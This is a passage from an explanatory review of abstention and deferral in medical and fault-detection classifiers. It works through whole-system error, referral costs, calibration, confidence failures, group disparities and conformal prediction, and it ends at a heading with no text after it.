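# Abstention and deferral in medical and fault-detection classifiers: do they reduce harmful errors, and what do the extra referrals cost?

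## What abstention and deferral mean, and how to count their effect

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of categories. In medicine, the case may be a mammogram or a retinal photograph, and the categories "disease" and "no disease". In industry, it may be a photograph of a machined part or vibration data from a bearing, and the categories may be "sound" and "faulty" or a list of known faults. An ordinary classifier always returns a category, even when its answer is little better than a guess. Some classifiers can also return "no decision". Research on this option goes back at least to 1957, when Chow weighed a fixed penalty for rejecting a case against the expected penalty for guessing. Names for it include the reject option, selective prediction and selective classification.

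A classifier abstains when it gives no decision on a case. Deferral, or referral, is abstention that also sends the case to a named recipient, such as a clinician, an engineer or a further test. A device that displays "inconclusive" without telling its owner what to do next has abstained but not deferred.

A classifier usually abstains based on a confidence score, which ranks its predictions from least to most reliable. The operator sets a threshold, and the classifier withholds a decision on every case that scores below it. The other cases are the retained cases. Their share of all cases is the coverage, and the rest is the referral rate, so a system with 80% coverage refers 20%. Selective risk is the error rate among the retained cases. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) note in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that predictions on rejected cases could be anything without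 affecting selective risk.

An error may be a false negative (a missed disease or fault) or a false positive (an alarm where there is none), and the two are seldom equally harmful. Rabanser (2025) notes in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that in healthcare a missed disease often does far more harm than an unnecessary follow-up test. Factories face a similar imbalance between shipping a cracked part and scrapping a good one.

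Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score ranks cases well, also lowers selective risk. Alshamlan (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, complains that medical imaging papers typically report accuracy before and after rejection at a single threshold without reporting coverage, even though discarding enough predictions can always raise accuracy among those retained.

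### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar ones

A classifier may abstain because a case is ambiguous or unfamiliar. The distinction comes from *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021).

A case is ambiguous when it falls where the known classes overlap. A faint shadow on a chest X-ray may be an early tumour in one patient and an old scar in another, with nothing in the image to tell them apart. More training images of the same kind will not help, because they lack the same information. A case can also be ambiguous because the model is too simple, for instance when it can only draw a straight line between classes that need a curved boundary.

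A case is unfamiliar when it resembles nothing in the training data. Examples are an image from a new scanner, a reading from a broken sensor, and a fault that nobody had recorded when engineers built the model. The usual confidence score detects such cases poorly. Most classifiers learn the border between classes, and their confidence reflects how far a case lies from that border, not how common similar inputs were in training. A signal from a detached sensor can therefore fall far from the border, on the "healthy" side, and receive a high score. Detecting it requires a separate check of how closely the input resembles the training data. Conformal prediction has the same weakness. It uses held-out labelled cases to produce sets of labels with a guaranteed long-run error rate, but the guarantee holds only while new cases resemble the held-out ones.

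The right recipient may also differ. An ambiguous case needs information that the first test did not supply, whereas a broken sensor needs a technician, because a second opinion on the same reading would help little.

### The whole-system identity

Selective risk leaves out whatever happens to a case after the model hands it over. The patient still has the disease or does not, and somebody still has to decide. Whole-system error counts every mistake, by model and by recipient, and divides by all cases. It splits into two terms:

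**whole-system error = coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × recipient's error rate on deferred cases**

The first term is the share of all cases on which the model decides and is wrong. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) call this the generalized risk and argue that it is a better basis than selective risk for comparing methods across thresholds. The second term is the share of all cases on which the model defers and the recipient is wrong. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) trained a model on a sum of this form, adding its losses on the cases it keeps to the decision-maker's losses on the cases it passes on. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write the same identity in terms of successes in *READY or Not*, a framework for judging whether an AI agent is fit to deploy.

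What deferral achieves follows in two lines. Let *m* be the fraction of deferred cases that the model would have got wrong had it decided them, and *h* the fraction of those same cases that the recipient gets wrong. The retained cases contribute the same errors with or without deferral, so they cancel, and what remains is

**fall in whole-system error = (1 − coverage) × (*m* − *h*)**

Deferral reduces errors only if *h* is smaller than *m*, meaning the recipient makes fewer errors on the deferred cases than the model would have. If the two are equal, deferral doesn't change the number of errors. If *h* is larger, deferral adds errors, even though selective risk may be very low.

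Average accuracy does not show whether the model or the doctor will do better on a particular case. Madras and colleagues imagine a melanoma detector that is unreliable on unpigmented tumours and so passes them to a doctor who is even worse at spotting them. The model should have kept those cases despite its uncertainty. Deferral can also help when the doctor is less accurate on average. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) examined the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. Doctors erred on roughly 5.5% of images and the algorithm on 4%, but dividing the images between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. This was partly because the algorithm's errors were concentrated in a small set of images, and partly because the calculation assumed that doctors would use the time saved to give extra opinions on the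 remaining images.

A clinician's general record is also not a reliable estimate of *h*, because the deferral rule selects a non-random set of cases. Chatrath and colleagues warn that the reviewer's success rate may change with the threshold, since a stricter rule may send systematically harder cases. For example, a scan that is too blurred for the model is often hard for the radiologist to read too.

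### A worked example

Suppose 10,000 people take a test and 100 of them are ill. Without deferral, the model misses 10 of the ill and raises 990 false alarms among the 9,900 healthy, so it makes 1,000 errors, a rate of 10%. Now suppose it defers the 2,000 cases on which it is least confident. These include 30 of the ill people, 7 of whom are among the model's 10 misses, and 600 of its false alarms.

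| True state | Model decides "ill" | Model decides "healthy" | Deferred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 67 | 3 | 30 | 100 |
| Healthy | 390 | 7,540 | 1,970 | 9,900 |

This layout has a history in medicine, where tests gave inconclusive results long before classifiers existed. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of methods, recommends showing inconclusive results in separate cells for people with and without the disease. The deferred column can then be counted in different ways, and the choice changes the result a great deal. Dropping it gives a sensitivity of 95.7%, because the model finds 67 of the remaining 70 ill people. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* advises against such exclusions and favours a conservative rule, "intention to diagnose", which counts every inconclusive result as an error, so the model finds 67 of 100. In terms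 of the identity, dropping the column ignores the recipient, while intention to diagnose assumes that the recipient gets every case wrong.

Among retained ill people, the miss rate has fallen from 10% to 4.3% (3 of 70). A study of the model alone would report this figure. The danger to all 100 ill people may not have halved, because it also depends on who reads the other 30.

Deferral reduces total misses only if the clinician detects more of the deferred ill people than the model would have, which is 23 of 30, or 76.7%. The model misses 3 ill people among the cases it keeps. A clinician who detects 80% of the deferred ill people misses 6, so total misses fall from 10 to 9. At 90% sensitivity, the clinician misses 3 and the total falls to 6. At 70%, the clinician misses 9 and the total rises to 12, even though the miss rate among retained ill people is still 4.3%.

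In this example, deferral mainly reduces false alarms. The model would have raised 600 false alarms among the 1,970 healthy people it deferred, a specificity of only 69.5%. A clinician with 90% specificity raises 197. Adding the 390 from the retained cases gives 587, down from 990 without deferral. The effect on missed disease is small and depends heavily on the clinician.

Counting errors only among accepted predictions can overstate the benefit of deferral, because it leaves out the errors clinicians make on deferred cases. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) defines "risk reduction" as the proportional fall in errors among automatically accepted predictions. In the example above, 3 of the 10 misses remain among accepted predictions, so this formula gives a 70% reduction. When the first clinician handles the deferred cases, total misses fall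 by 10%.

### Referrals per error averted

Whether a deferral rule is worthwhile depends on the work it creates as well as the errors it prevents. A simple measure is the number of referrals per error averted, which is the number of extra cases sent for review divided by the fall in the number of whole-system errors. From the formula above, this equals 1 ÷ (*m* − *h*), where *m* and *h* are the model's and the recipient's error rates on deferred cases. The "number needed to treat" in clinical trials is calculated the same way.

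The table gives the measure for each clinician, all with 90% specificity on the deferred cases.

| Who decides the 2,000 deferred cases | Misses | False alarms | Whole-system error | Referrals per error averted | Referrals per miss averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model (no deferral) | 10 | 990 | 10.00% | – | – |
| Clinician, 70% sensitivity | 12 | 587 | 5.99% | 4.99 | misses rise |
| Clinician, 80% sensitivity | 9 | 587 | 5.96% | 4.95 | 2,000 |
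| Clinician, 90% sensitivity | 6 | 587 | 5.93% | 4.91 | 500 |

Both clinicians need about five referrals to avert one error of any kind, but they differ widely on missed diagnoses. The 80% clinician reviews 2,000 cases for each missed diagnosis averted, and the 90% clinician reviews 500. Even a perfect reader would need to review 286, because the deferred cases include only 7 misses.

Pooling the two kinds of error can mislead even more. A recipient who declared all 2,000 deferred people healthy without examining them would miss all 30 who were ill and raise no false alarms. The system would then have 33 misses and 390 false alarms in total, an error rate of 4.23%, which is lower than any clinician in the table achieves. Where disease or faults are rare, the measure is of little use unless one calculates it separately for false negatives or weights each error by how serious it is.

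Published figures often give at least a lower bound on the number of referrals needed to avert one error. Alshamlan's classifier made 34 errors on 1,000 brain images. The rule withheld 18 cases, of which 12 were errors, and selective risk fell from 3.40% to 2.24%. A perfect reader of those 18 images would avert 12 errors, at 1.5 referrals each. No radiologist read them, and Alshamlan calls the finding exploratory. The result was less favourable in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, where Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested a detector of gut abnormalities on images whose resolution differed from that of its training set. Accuracy was 68.3% on all images and 85.2% on the quarter on which the model was most confident. The identity implies that the model would have been right on about 63% of the other three-quarters, so a perfect reader would need about 2.7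 referrals to avert each error. That reader would still have three-quarters of the original workload, and the model would miss 39% of the abnormal images among those it kept.

The measure counts a two-minute second look and a biopsy as the same unit of work. Its baseline is also a model that would otherwise decide every case. Where clinicians already read every case, a deferring model reduces the number of reviews, and the important comparison is whether it makes more errors than the clinicians did on the cases it decides itself.

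### Three levels of evidence

Studies of abstention differ in how much of the identity they measure, and their results deserve different weight accordingly.

The lowest level is retained-case accuracy. Researchers run a model on stored, labelled cases, let it abstain, and report coverage and selective risk. The results give the first term of the identity and the number of model errors the abstention rule catches, but not the recipient's error. Researchers can still calculate how well the recipient would have to perform. For example, Chatrath and colleagues' framework computes both a system's reliability and the lowest reviewer performance at which the system would still meet its target.

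Researchers who simulate teams estimate the second term from records. They collect independent decisions from clinicians and the model on the same cases, then calculate what would have happened if the model had decided some cases and the clinicians the rest. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* that this method assumes people decide the same way when told the model has abstained as they do without a model. Their experiment with 259 clinicians contradicted that assumption. Simulations also do not account for a growing queue or for readers seeing only hard cases.

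Live outcomes are the highest level. Clinicians or inspectors work with the deferring system on real cases as they arrive, and researchers count the cancers found, defects missed and referrals made, and measure the delay. Experiments that give working clinicians written cases, as Jabbour and colleagues did, fall between simulation and live use, because real clinicians make the decisions but those decisions don't affect patients.

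Medicine has long graded diagnostic tests in a similar way. *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of 173 commercial products, sorts studies on a six-level scale adapted from one Fryback and Thornbury published in 1991. The levels run from technical feasibility and stand-alone accuracy, through changes in diagnosis and treatment, to patient outcomes and effects on society. *Beyond Accuracy* reports that Fryback and Thornbury considered each level necessary but none sufficient alone. The same is true of abstention. A confidence score that cannot find the model's errors on stored data is unlikely to find them in a clinic. But success on stored data shows only which cases to refer, and whoever receives those cases must still get them right.

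## Deferring when the model's confidence is low

The simplest deferral rule refers every case whose confidence score falls below a threshold, regardless of who receives the case or how well they would handle it. The rule works well only if the score ranks the model's mistakes below its correct answers and the threshold reflects both the harm from mistakes and the burden of referrals.

### Where the score comes from

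Most image classifiers are neural networks whose last layer produces one raw number per class. The softmax function takes the exponential of each number and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive values that add up to one. Raw outputs of 2 for "disease" and 0 for "healthy" become 0.88 and 0.12. The largest of these values, the top softmax probability, is a confidence score that needs no extra computation. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) uses it as its only score and calls it a strong baseline. Entropy, a common alternative, measures how evenly the probability is spread over all the classes. With two classes, it ranks cases in the same order as the top softmax probability.

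A softmax value comes from a single set of network weights. Another training run on the same images would have produced different weights, and perhaps a different answer. Engineers can measure this variation directly with an ensemble, in which they train several networks from different random starts and use their disagreement as the uncertainty. This takes several times the training and storage of a single network.

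Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar effect from one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, so that the network does not rely on a few of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same image through the network repeatedly, and use the average output as the prediction and the spread of the outputs as the uncertainty. The brain-tumour study *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) uses 20 passes per scan. Mobiny, Singh and Nguyen (2019), in *Risk-Aware Machine Learning Classifier for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, needed only 10, which took less than a tenth of a second on a desktop computer.

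*Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (Leibig, Allken and colleagues, 2017) gives examples of how much a network's predictions for a retinal photograph vary across repeated passes. One diseased eye received a disease probability of 1.0 on every pass, so the spread was zero. For another image, the probability averaged 0.36 with a standard deviation of 0.14, and the network correctly classified it as healthy. For a third, the probability averaged 0.68 with a standard deviation of 0.27, and the network wrongly classified it as diseased.

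Some newer networks estimate their uncertainty in a single pass. Mahin and Li (2026), in *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions*, trained a network to output an amount of "evidence" for each class instead of a probability. The network's uncertainty is the number of classes divided by the sum of the total evidence and the number of classes. With two classes, the uncertainty is 1 when there is no evidence and 0.1 when the evidence totals 18 units.

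### Chow's rule and unequal costs

Chow's rule sets the confidence threshold for referral from the penalties assigned to errors and referrals. In the version Rabanser sets out, a correct answer has no penalty and an abstention has a fixed one. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error and *c* for a referral. If the top class has probability *p*, the average penalty for answering is 1 − *p*, so referral is at least as good whenever *p* is at most 1 − *c*. A clinic that considers a referral a tenth as bad as an error should therefore refer every case whose top probability is 0.9 or lower. With two classes, the top probability is never below one half, so a referral is never worth making if it is more than half as bad as an error.

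Chow's rule in this form treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. To separate them, let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease, and let C_FN, C_FP and R be the costs of a false negative, a false positive and a referral. Calling the patient healthy costs *p* × C_FN on average. Calling the patient ill costs (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Referral costs R either way. It is the cheapest option when R is below both of the other amounts, which gives

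**refer when R ÷ C_FN < *p* < 1 − R ÷ C_FP**

Setting both error costs to 1 and R to *c* brings back Chow's rule.

If a miss costs 100, a false alarm 5 and a referral 1, the model minimises expected cost by clearing patients whose probability of disease is below 1%, classifying those above 80% as ill, and referring the rest. If a referral costs more than about 4.8, the model does best to decide every case itself, with a cut-off near 5%.

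The referral band is lopsided, so no threshold on the top class probability can reproduce it. A patient with a 5% probability of disease falls inside the band, while one with an 82% probability falls outside it, even though the model is 95% confident that the first is healthy and only 82% confident that the second is ill. A system that refers the least confident cases will keep the first patient and refer the second, which is the wrong way round when missing a disease does serious harm.

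The formula also assumes that the recipient never errs. If the clinician detects 90% of ill patients and clears 90% of healthy ones, each referral adds an expected cost of 10 if the patient is ill (a one-in-ten chance of a miss costing 100) and 0.5 if the patient is healthy. Repeating the comparison with these amounts gives a band from about 0.017 to 0.24. The lower limit hardly changes, but the upper limit falls sharply. Above 0.24, acting on the model's alarm at once has a lower expected cost than referral, because the clinician might send an ill patient home.

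Hospitals may find it easier to name tolerable error rates than prices. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) proves that two cut-offs on the likelihood ratio are again the best rule for capping each kind of error separately among the cases the classifier decides. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the observed data are under each class.

A more sophisticated uncertainty score can also fail to help when some errors are much worse than others. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) examines a classifier that predicts whether river water will exceed 18°C, a temperature that can harm salmon, and refers uncertain cases to fallible reviewers. An estimator that combined six uncertainty signals did not reliably beat a simple recalibration of the model's confidence for each class. Ranking errors better did not necessarily lower the cost.

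### Ranking, calibration and the risk–coverage curve

An operator can set the threshold to fix the workload, for example by referring the least confident 20% of cases. The score then only has to rank the cases correctly. If the operator instead derives the threshold from costs, as above, the probabilities must also be right, meaning that about 1% of the patients to whom the model gives a 1% probability of disease must have it.

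A model's probabilities can be accurate in one clinic and wrong in another. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) notes that decisions based on class probabilities shift when the balance of classes shifts. Suppose a skin-lesion model was trained on an archive in which 20% of lesions needed a biopsy, and a general practice uses it where only 2% do. If nothing else differs, Bayes' rule implies that a lesion given a 10% probability of needing a biopsy has a true probability of about 0.9%. The cost rule would then refer a patient it would have cleared had the model given the true probability.

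A risk–coverage curve shows how well the confidence score ranks cases at every threshold. The evaluator removes test cases one at a time, starting with the least confident, and plots the error rate among the remaining cases (the selective risk) against their share of the total (the coverage). A useless score gives a flat curve on average, because removing cases at random doesn't change the expected error rate. If the score ranked every error below every correct prediction, a model with 87% accuracy would make no mistakes at any coverage up to 87%. The area under the curve is the selective risk averaged over all coverages, so lower is better.

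Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, analysed why real curves fall short of the perfect one. They bound the shortfall by the sum of five terms: labels that the input cannot determine, a model too limited for the task, errors in the ranking, the small size of the test sample, and a remainder for imperfect training and changed data. Their most practical result is that temperature scaling, the usual recalibration method, rarely changes which case ranks above which. It divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before the softmax, which can make the probabilities more accurate, but a clinic that refers a fixed 20% of patients would refer almost the same ones before and after. Improving the ranking requires further information, such as the network's internal features or the outputs of several models.

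### What the retrospective studies found

The best-known early demonstration is by Leibig and colleagues, who trained a network on 35,126 retinal photographs from a public competition to separate eyes with any diabetic retinopathy from healthy ones. They tested it on 53,576 others. About 73% of the images showed no disease. When they removed the 20% of images whose predictions varied most under Monte Carlo dropout, accuracy on the rest was at least 90%, compared with about 87% when they removed 20% at random. Removing the least certain images also helped on a separate collection of 1,200 images from another source, where the area under the ROC curve (the chance that a randomly chosen diseased eye scores higher than a healthy one) rose from 0.936 on all images to 0.956 on the most certain 80%.

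In several configurations, the network also met the English screening programme's standard of 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity while referring between 0% and 20% of the images. Where it needed referrals to meet the standard, its sensitivity and specificity cover only the images it did not refer.

The skin-lesion results of Mahin and Li look much stronger. Their 10,010 records came from a public archive, and each included a close-up image, the patient's age and sex, and the position of the lesion. The network predicted whether the lesion needed a biopsy. Mahin and Li split the patients into ten groups and tested on each in turn (tenfold cross-validation), but they did not test on data from elsewhere. Accuracy was 92.4% with no referrals. It rose to 95.1% on the remaining cases when the network referred the least certain 10%, and to 98.2% when it referred 20%.

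These figures imply that the network would have been right on only about 69% of the cases it referred. Before referral it made 761 errors (149 missed biopsies and 612 false alarms). At 20% referral it keeps about 8,008 cases and is wrong on 1.8% of them, or 144, so the other 617 errors must be among the 2,002 referred cases. By the whole-system identity, a dermatologist who is less than 69% accurate on those referred cases makes the whole system less accurate than the network alone, even though the network is 98.2% accurate on the cases it keeps.

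Neither Mahin and Li nor Mobiny and colleagues had dermatologists read the lesions. Mobiny and colleagues, whose network sorted lesions into seven diagnoses, instead calculated how accurate the network and a dermatologist would be as a team. They took dermatologists' accuracy from earlier reports, where it ranged from 60% for beginners to 80% for experienced readers. With dermatologists who were 60% accurate, every referral policy did worse than the network alone. With dermatologists who were 80% accurate, the team's accuracy came close to 90% when the network referred about 35% of cases, compared with 83.6% for the network alone.

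For the 2026 skin system, readers in the same accuracy range could either raise or lower total errors. A reader who is 60% accurate would make 801 errors on the referred lesions, raising the total from 761 to 945. One who is 80% accurate would make 400, lowering the total to 544. These totals are not forecasts, because the readers' actual accuracy is uncertain. Choosing between biopsy and no biopsy is easier than choosing among seven diagnoses, but lesions the network classifies with low confidence may also be harder than average for people.

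| Study | Cases referred | Model's accuracy on all cases | On cases kept | On cases referred (break-even for the reader) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leibig and colleagues, retina | 20% | about 87% | about 90% | about 75% |
| Mobiny and colleagues, skin | 25% | 83.6% | 90% | 64% |
| Mobiny and colleagues, skin | 40% | 83.6% | 95% | 67% |
| Mahin and Li, skin | 10% | 92.4% | 95.1% | 68% |
| Mahin and Li, skin | 20% | 92.4% | 98.2% | 69% |

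The last column, calculated from the other three, shows how well each score ranks the cases. The fifth of cases that the retinal network referred contained a little under 40% of its errors, whereas the fifth referred by the 2026 skin network contained about 80%. Part of that difference may disappear on images from another hospital, and Mahin and Li say that testing on such images is the necessary next step.

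Accuracy also gives misses and false alarms equal weight. If each miss counts as 100 units of harm and each false alarm as 5, the skin network's 149 misses account for 14,900 units and its 612 false alarms for 3,060. A referral rule that removed every false alarm but no misses would raise accuracy to 98.5% and leave more than four-fifths of the harm.

Results are less consistent for text than for images. Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*, compared a wide range of uncertainty scores on hospital notes, outpatient records and writings by people with and without depression or anxiety. On outpatient diagnosis, the best score raised accuracy by 15% when the model rejected the most uncertain 40% of records. That score combined a measure of ambiguity with a measure of how unusual the record was.

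To compare tasks, they rescaled the area under the curve so that 0 means no better than random rejection and 1 means a perfect ranking. On outpatient records, the top softmax probability reached 0.40 and the best combined score 0.47. For predicting death in hospital, Monte Carlo dropout did best, at 0.49. For assigning diagnostic codes, the same method scored between −0.04 and −0.23, which is worse than referring cases at random. On one of the anxiety datasets, the softmax score fell to −0.29, though results varied a good deal between runs because the data were so limited. A hospital cannot assume that a confidence score that worked on one task will work on another, even with similar documents and models.

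### Mistakes made with high confidence

A threshold catches a mistake only if the model's confidence is low. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) defines a silent failure as a wrong prediction with a high confidence score. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets, using test images similar to the training images, and concluded that failure detection was "far from being solved". Bungert and colleagues tested nine scores on chest X-rays, skin images, microscope images of cells and CT scans of lung nodules that differed from the training data. Some images were blurred, noisy or too bright, some came from other sites, and some showed variants of a disease that the training set had left out.

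Confidence scores were least reliable when the disease itself looked different from the training examples. On skin images like those in training, the area under the risk–coverage curve was 0.5% for the softmax score, meaning that the error rate averaged 0.5% across all thresholds. On two types of lesion absent from training, one benign and one malignant, it was 49%. That is about the same as guessing at random between two classes, and a stricter confidence threshold would hardly have helped. The best of the nine scores lowered it only to 45.5%. The figure rose from 15% to 23% for chest X-rays from another source, and from about 7% to 12% for lung nodules of an unfamiliar shape or texture.

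Plots of the network's internal representation show how this happens. Malignant lesions from one new hospital were smaller, brighter and rounder than those in the training set, and in those respects resembled benign lesions. The network placed some of them deep inside its "benign" cluster, far from the border where confidence drops. The networks in the study are several years old, and newer ones may handle a given change in the data better.

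None of the nine scores beat the plain softmax probability across all the tests. Monte Carlo dropout combined with softmax did best overall, but by a small margin (14.9% against 15.3% on ordinary chest X-rays, for example). Performance also depended on how the images had changed. One score did best on skin images from a New York cancer centre but poorly on images from a Barcelona hospital. Dropout improved results on X-rays that were too bright but worsened them on ones that were too dark.

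This seems to contradict Leibig and colleagues, who found that referral by dropout gave a consistent improvement and referral by softmax did not, but the two studies used different measures. Leibig and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the model separates diseased from healthy cases among those it keeps, whereas Bungert and colleagues counted errors. Pugnana and Ruggieri, cited in the Pap smear study, showed that a method can do well on error rates but poorly on ranking measures. For a clinic that acts on the model's yes or no, the error count is more relevant, provided it separates misses from false alarms.

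### Rare conditions

The errors that a confidence threshold misses may also be concentrated in one disease. In the study by Mobiny and colleagues, referral improved the network's accuracy on five of the seven kinds of lesion. The exceptions were dermatofibroma, a harmless growth, and melanoma, the most dangerous lesion in the set. For these two, the network's uncertainty did not differ significantly between right and wrong predictions, so the threshold could not separate them. The overall gain in accuracy does not reveal this problem because most of the images showed ordinary moles.

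Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, found a related problem on a larger scale in networks that use an intensive-care patient's record, a chest X-ray or both to predict which of 25 conditions the patient has. The network that used both was best at distinguishing patients with a condition from those without it, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.739. When it abstained on uncertain cases, this fell to 0.705, averaged over all abstention thresholds. The area under the precision–recall curve, which puts more weight on finding the rare positive cases, fell from 0.449 to about 0.40.

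They attribute the decline to calibration that differs by class. The standard measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by predicted probability and averages the gaps between predicted probability and observed frequency across the groups. For the combined network, it was 2.08 percentage points over all patients, which looks excellent, but 49.20 points for patients who had the condition in question. Across the 25 conditions, abstention helped less when the calibration error for patients with the condition was higher. Two other network designs showed the same relationship.

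Lechuga López and colleagues interpret the 49.20 as overconfidence, but their formula uses only patients who have the condition. The observed frequency in that group is always 100%, so the "error" is the gap between the stated probability and 100%. Even a perfectly calibrated model scores badly on this measure when a condition is rare and hard to detect. If 5% of patients have the condition and the model gives every patient a 5% probability, the calibration error is zero overall and 95 among those who have it. One of the 25 conditions, a group of upper respiratory diseases, shows this pattern, with an error of 0.68 overall and 92.06 among patients who had it.

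The figure does show that patients with rare conditions receive low probabilities, which is a serious problem for a referral rule. Under an entropy-based rule, a patient who has the disease but gets a probability of 0.08 counts as a confident negative, so the patient is not referred and goes undiagnosed. The cost-based band from 0.01 to 0.80 would have led to a referral. Much of this failure therefore comes from applying a symmetric rule to a problem with asymmetric costs. A hospital could correct that part without retraining the network, but it would have to accept far more referrals.

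The falls in the two areas should be interpreted with similar care, because both measures become unstable when very few patients with the condition remain among the retained cases, as Lechuga López and colleagues observed at extreme thresholds. The network's error rate on the retained cases might have fallen at the same time.

They also tried two remedies. Temperature scaling left the selective area under the ROC curve at 0.705, as Rabanser and Papernot's analysis would predict. Giving rare positive cases more weight in training raised it to 0.764 and the precision–recall figure to 0.532, but also increased the overall calibration error to 4.88. For individual conditions, however, the gains were inconsistent and seldom statistically significant. Poor calibration also limited the method of Vazhentsev and colleagues, who let a model withhold single diagnostic codes instead of whole records.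 Withholding 10% of the codes helped, but at higher rates performance dropped sharply because a common threshold applied to poorly calibrated classes discarded too many correct positive codes.

### Unequal effects across groups of patients

Abstention can also favour some patients over others within the same diagnosis. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets in which a misleading shortcut gives the right answer most of the time. The medical dataset used 156,848 chest X-rays to test detection of fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then misses fluid in patients without a tube, who may still need a diagnosis.

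On all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the model abstained more, but accuracy in the worst-served group did not always rise. It fell steadily on a set of celebrity photographs, and it rose and then fell on the chest X-rays. On a language task, it rose from 65% to 75% as the share of cases the model answered fell to half. Accuracy in the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two widened from 12 points to 20 even though every group gained.

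The explanation lies in how confidence is distributed within each group. Give every correct prediction its confidence as a positive number and every wrong one its confidence as a negative number, and suppose that the values in each group form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Abstention removes the part of the curve around zero. In a group where the model is right 90% of the time, removing everything between −1 and 1 raises accuracy to 98%. In a group where the model is right 40% of the time, the same cut lowers accuracy to 32%, because the confident predictions that remain are mostly wrong. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric curves, accuracy rises steadily with more abstention if it starts above 50% and falls steadily if it starts below.

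They also compared each model with a hypothetical one that makes the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but spreads them without regard to group. The real models did worse on the worst-served group, so the choice of which predictions to withhold was adding to the disparity.

As a remedy, they changed how the classifier was trained and left the threshold alone. They trained networks to minimise the loss in whichever group was doing worst, which made accuracy more equal before any abstention. Accuracy in the worst-served group then improved as coverage fell on all five datasets, although small gaps remained on the chest X-rays. The method requires each patient's group label during training. For the tube problem, somebody has to suspect the shortcut and then label which X-rays show a tube.

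*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that handing uncertain cases to people is "far from a neutral fix", because uncertainty tends to concentrate in groups with little training data. Patients in those groups are referred more often, so they face any delays that referral causes and depend more on the quality of the human decision. Other researchers have designed rules that balance abstention across groups, but *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) objects that such methods usually check only broad groups and can leave disparities between smaller subgroups in place. It proposes settling uncertain cases in small subgroups by drawing on the larger groups that contain them, and abstaining only where the evidence rules out every consistent prediction.

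Equal accuracy on the retained cases would not show that groups fare equally overall either. Jones and colleagues measured only those cases, and left open both the cost of abstention and the fairness of referring some groups more often than others. If clinicians diagnose the referred patients accurately, a group referred more often may end up with fewer missed diagnoses than one referred less often. But if clinicians make the same pattern of errors as the model, for instance because they too find fluid harder to see when there is no tube, referral will shift the disparity from the model's decisions to the clinicians' without reducing it.

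## Rejecting unfamiliar inputs and capping the error rate

A hospital cannot tell from a confidence threshold how many mistakes to expect. The threshold also misses errors that a model makes confidently on patients unlike those in its training data. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from held-out cases so that the long-run error rate stays under a limit the hospital chooses. Some systems also compare each new patient's data with earlier patients' data and withhold the prediction when the two differ too much.

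### A two-class example

Suppose a model gives each patient a probability of being ill, and a clinic has 19 patients with known diagnoses who were not in the training data. The clinic gives each of them a score equal to one minus the probability the model gave to the patient's true condition. If the model gave a patient a 90% probability of illness, the score is 0.10 if the patient is ill and 0.90 if the patient is healthy.

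To include the true label at least 90% of the time, the clinic sorts the 19 scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at rank (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18 as its cut-off. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule as rank (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where *n* is the number of held-out cases and α is the tolerated error rate. If the cut-off is 0.60, the clinic tries both labels on each new patient and keeps every label that scores 0.60 or less.

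| Model's probability of illness | Score for "ill" | Score for "healthy" | Labels kept | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | ill | decide "ill" |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | both | refer |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | healthy | decide "healthy" |

A more accurate model would produce lower scores. With a cut-off of 0.30, a label needs a probability of at least 0.70, so the patient at 0.55 gets no label and the clinic refers that patient too.

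With two classes and this score, the method therefore refers everyone whose probability falls between two limits, much like the cost-based rule for unequal errors, but the limits come from the model's record on held-out patients instead of from prices. An empty set here shows only that the probability was close to one half, although users of the method often treat it as a sign that a case is unlike the training data. The detached sensor described earlier would still get the single label "healthy".

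### What the guarantee covers

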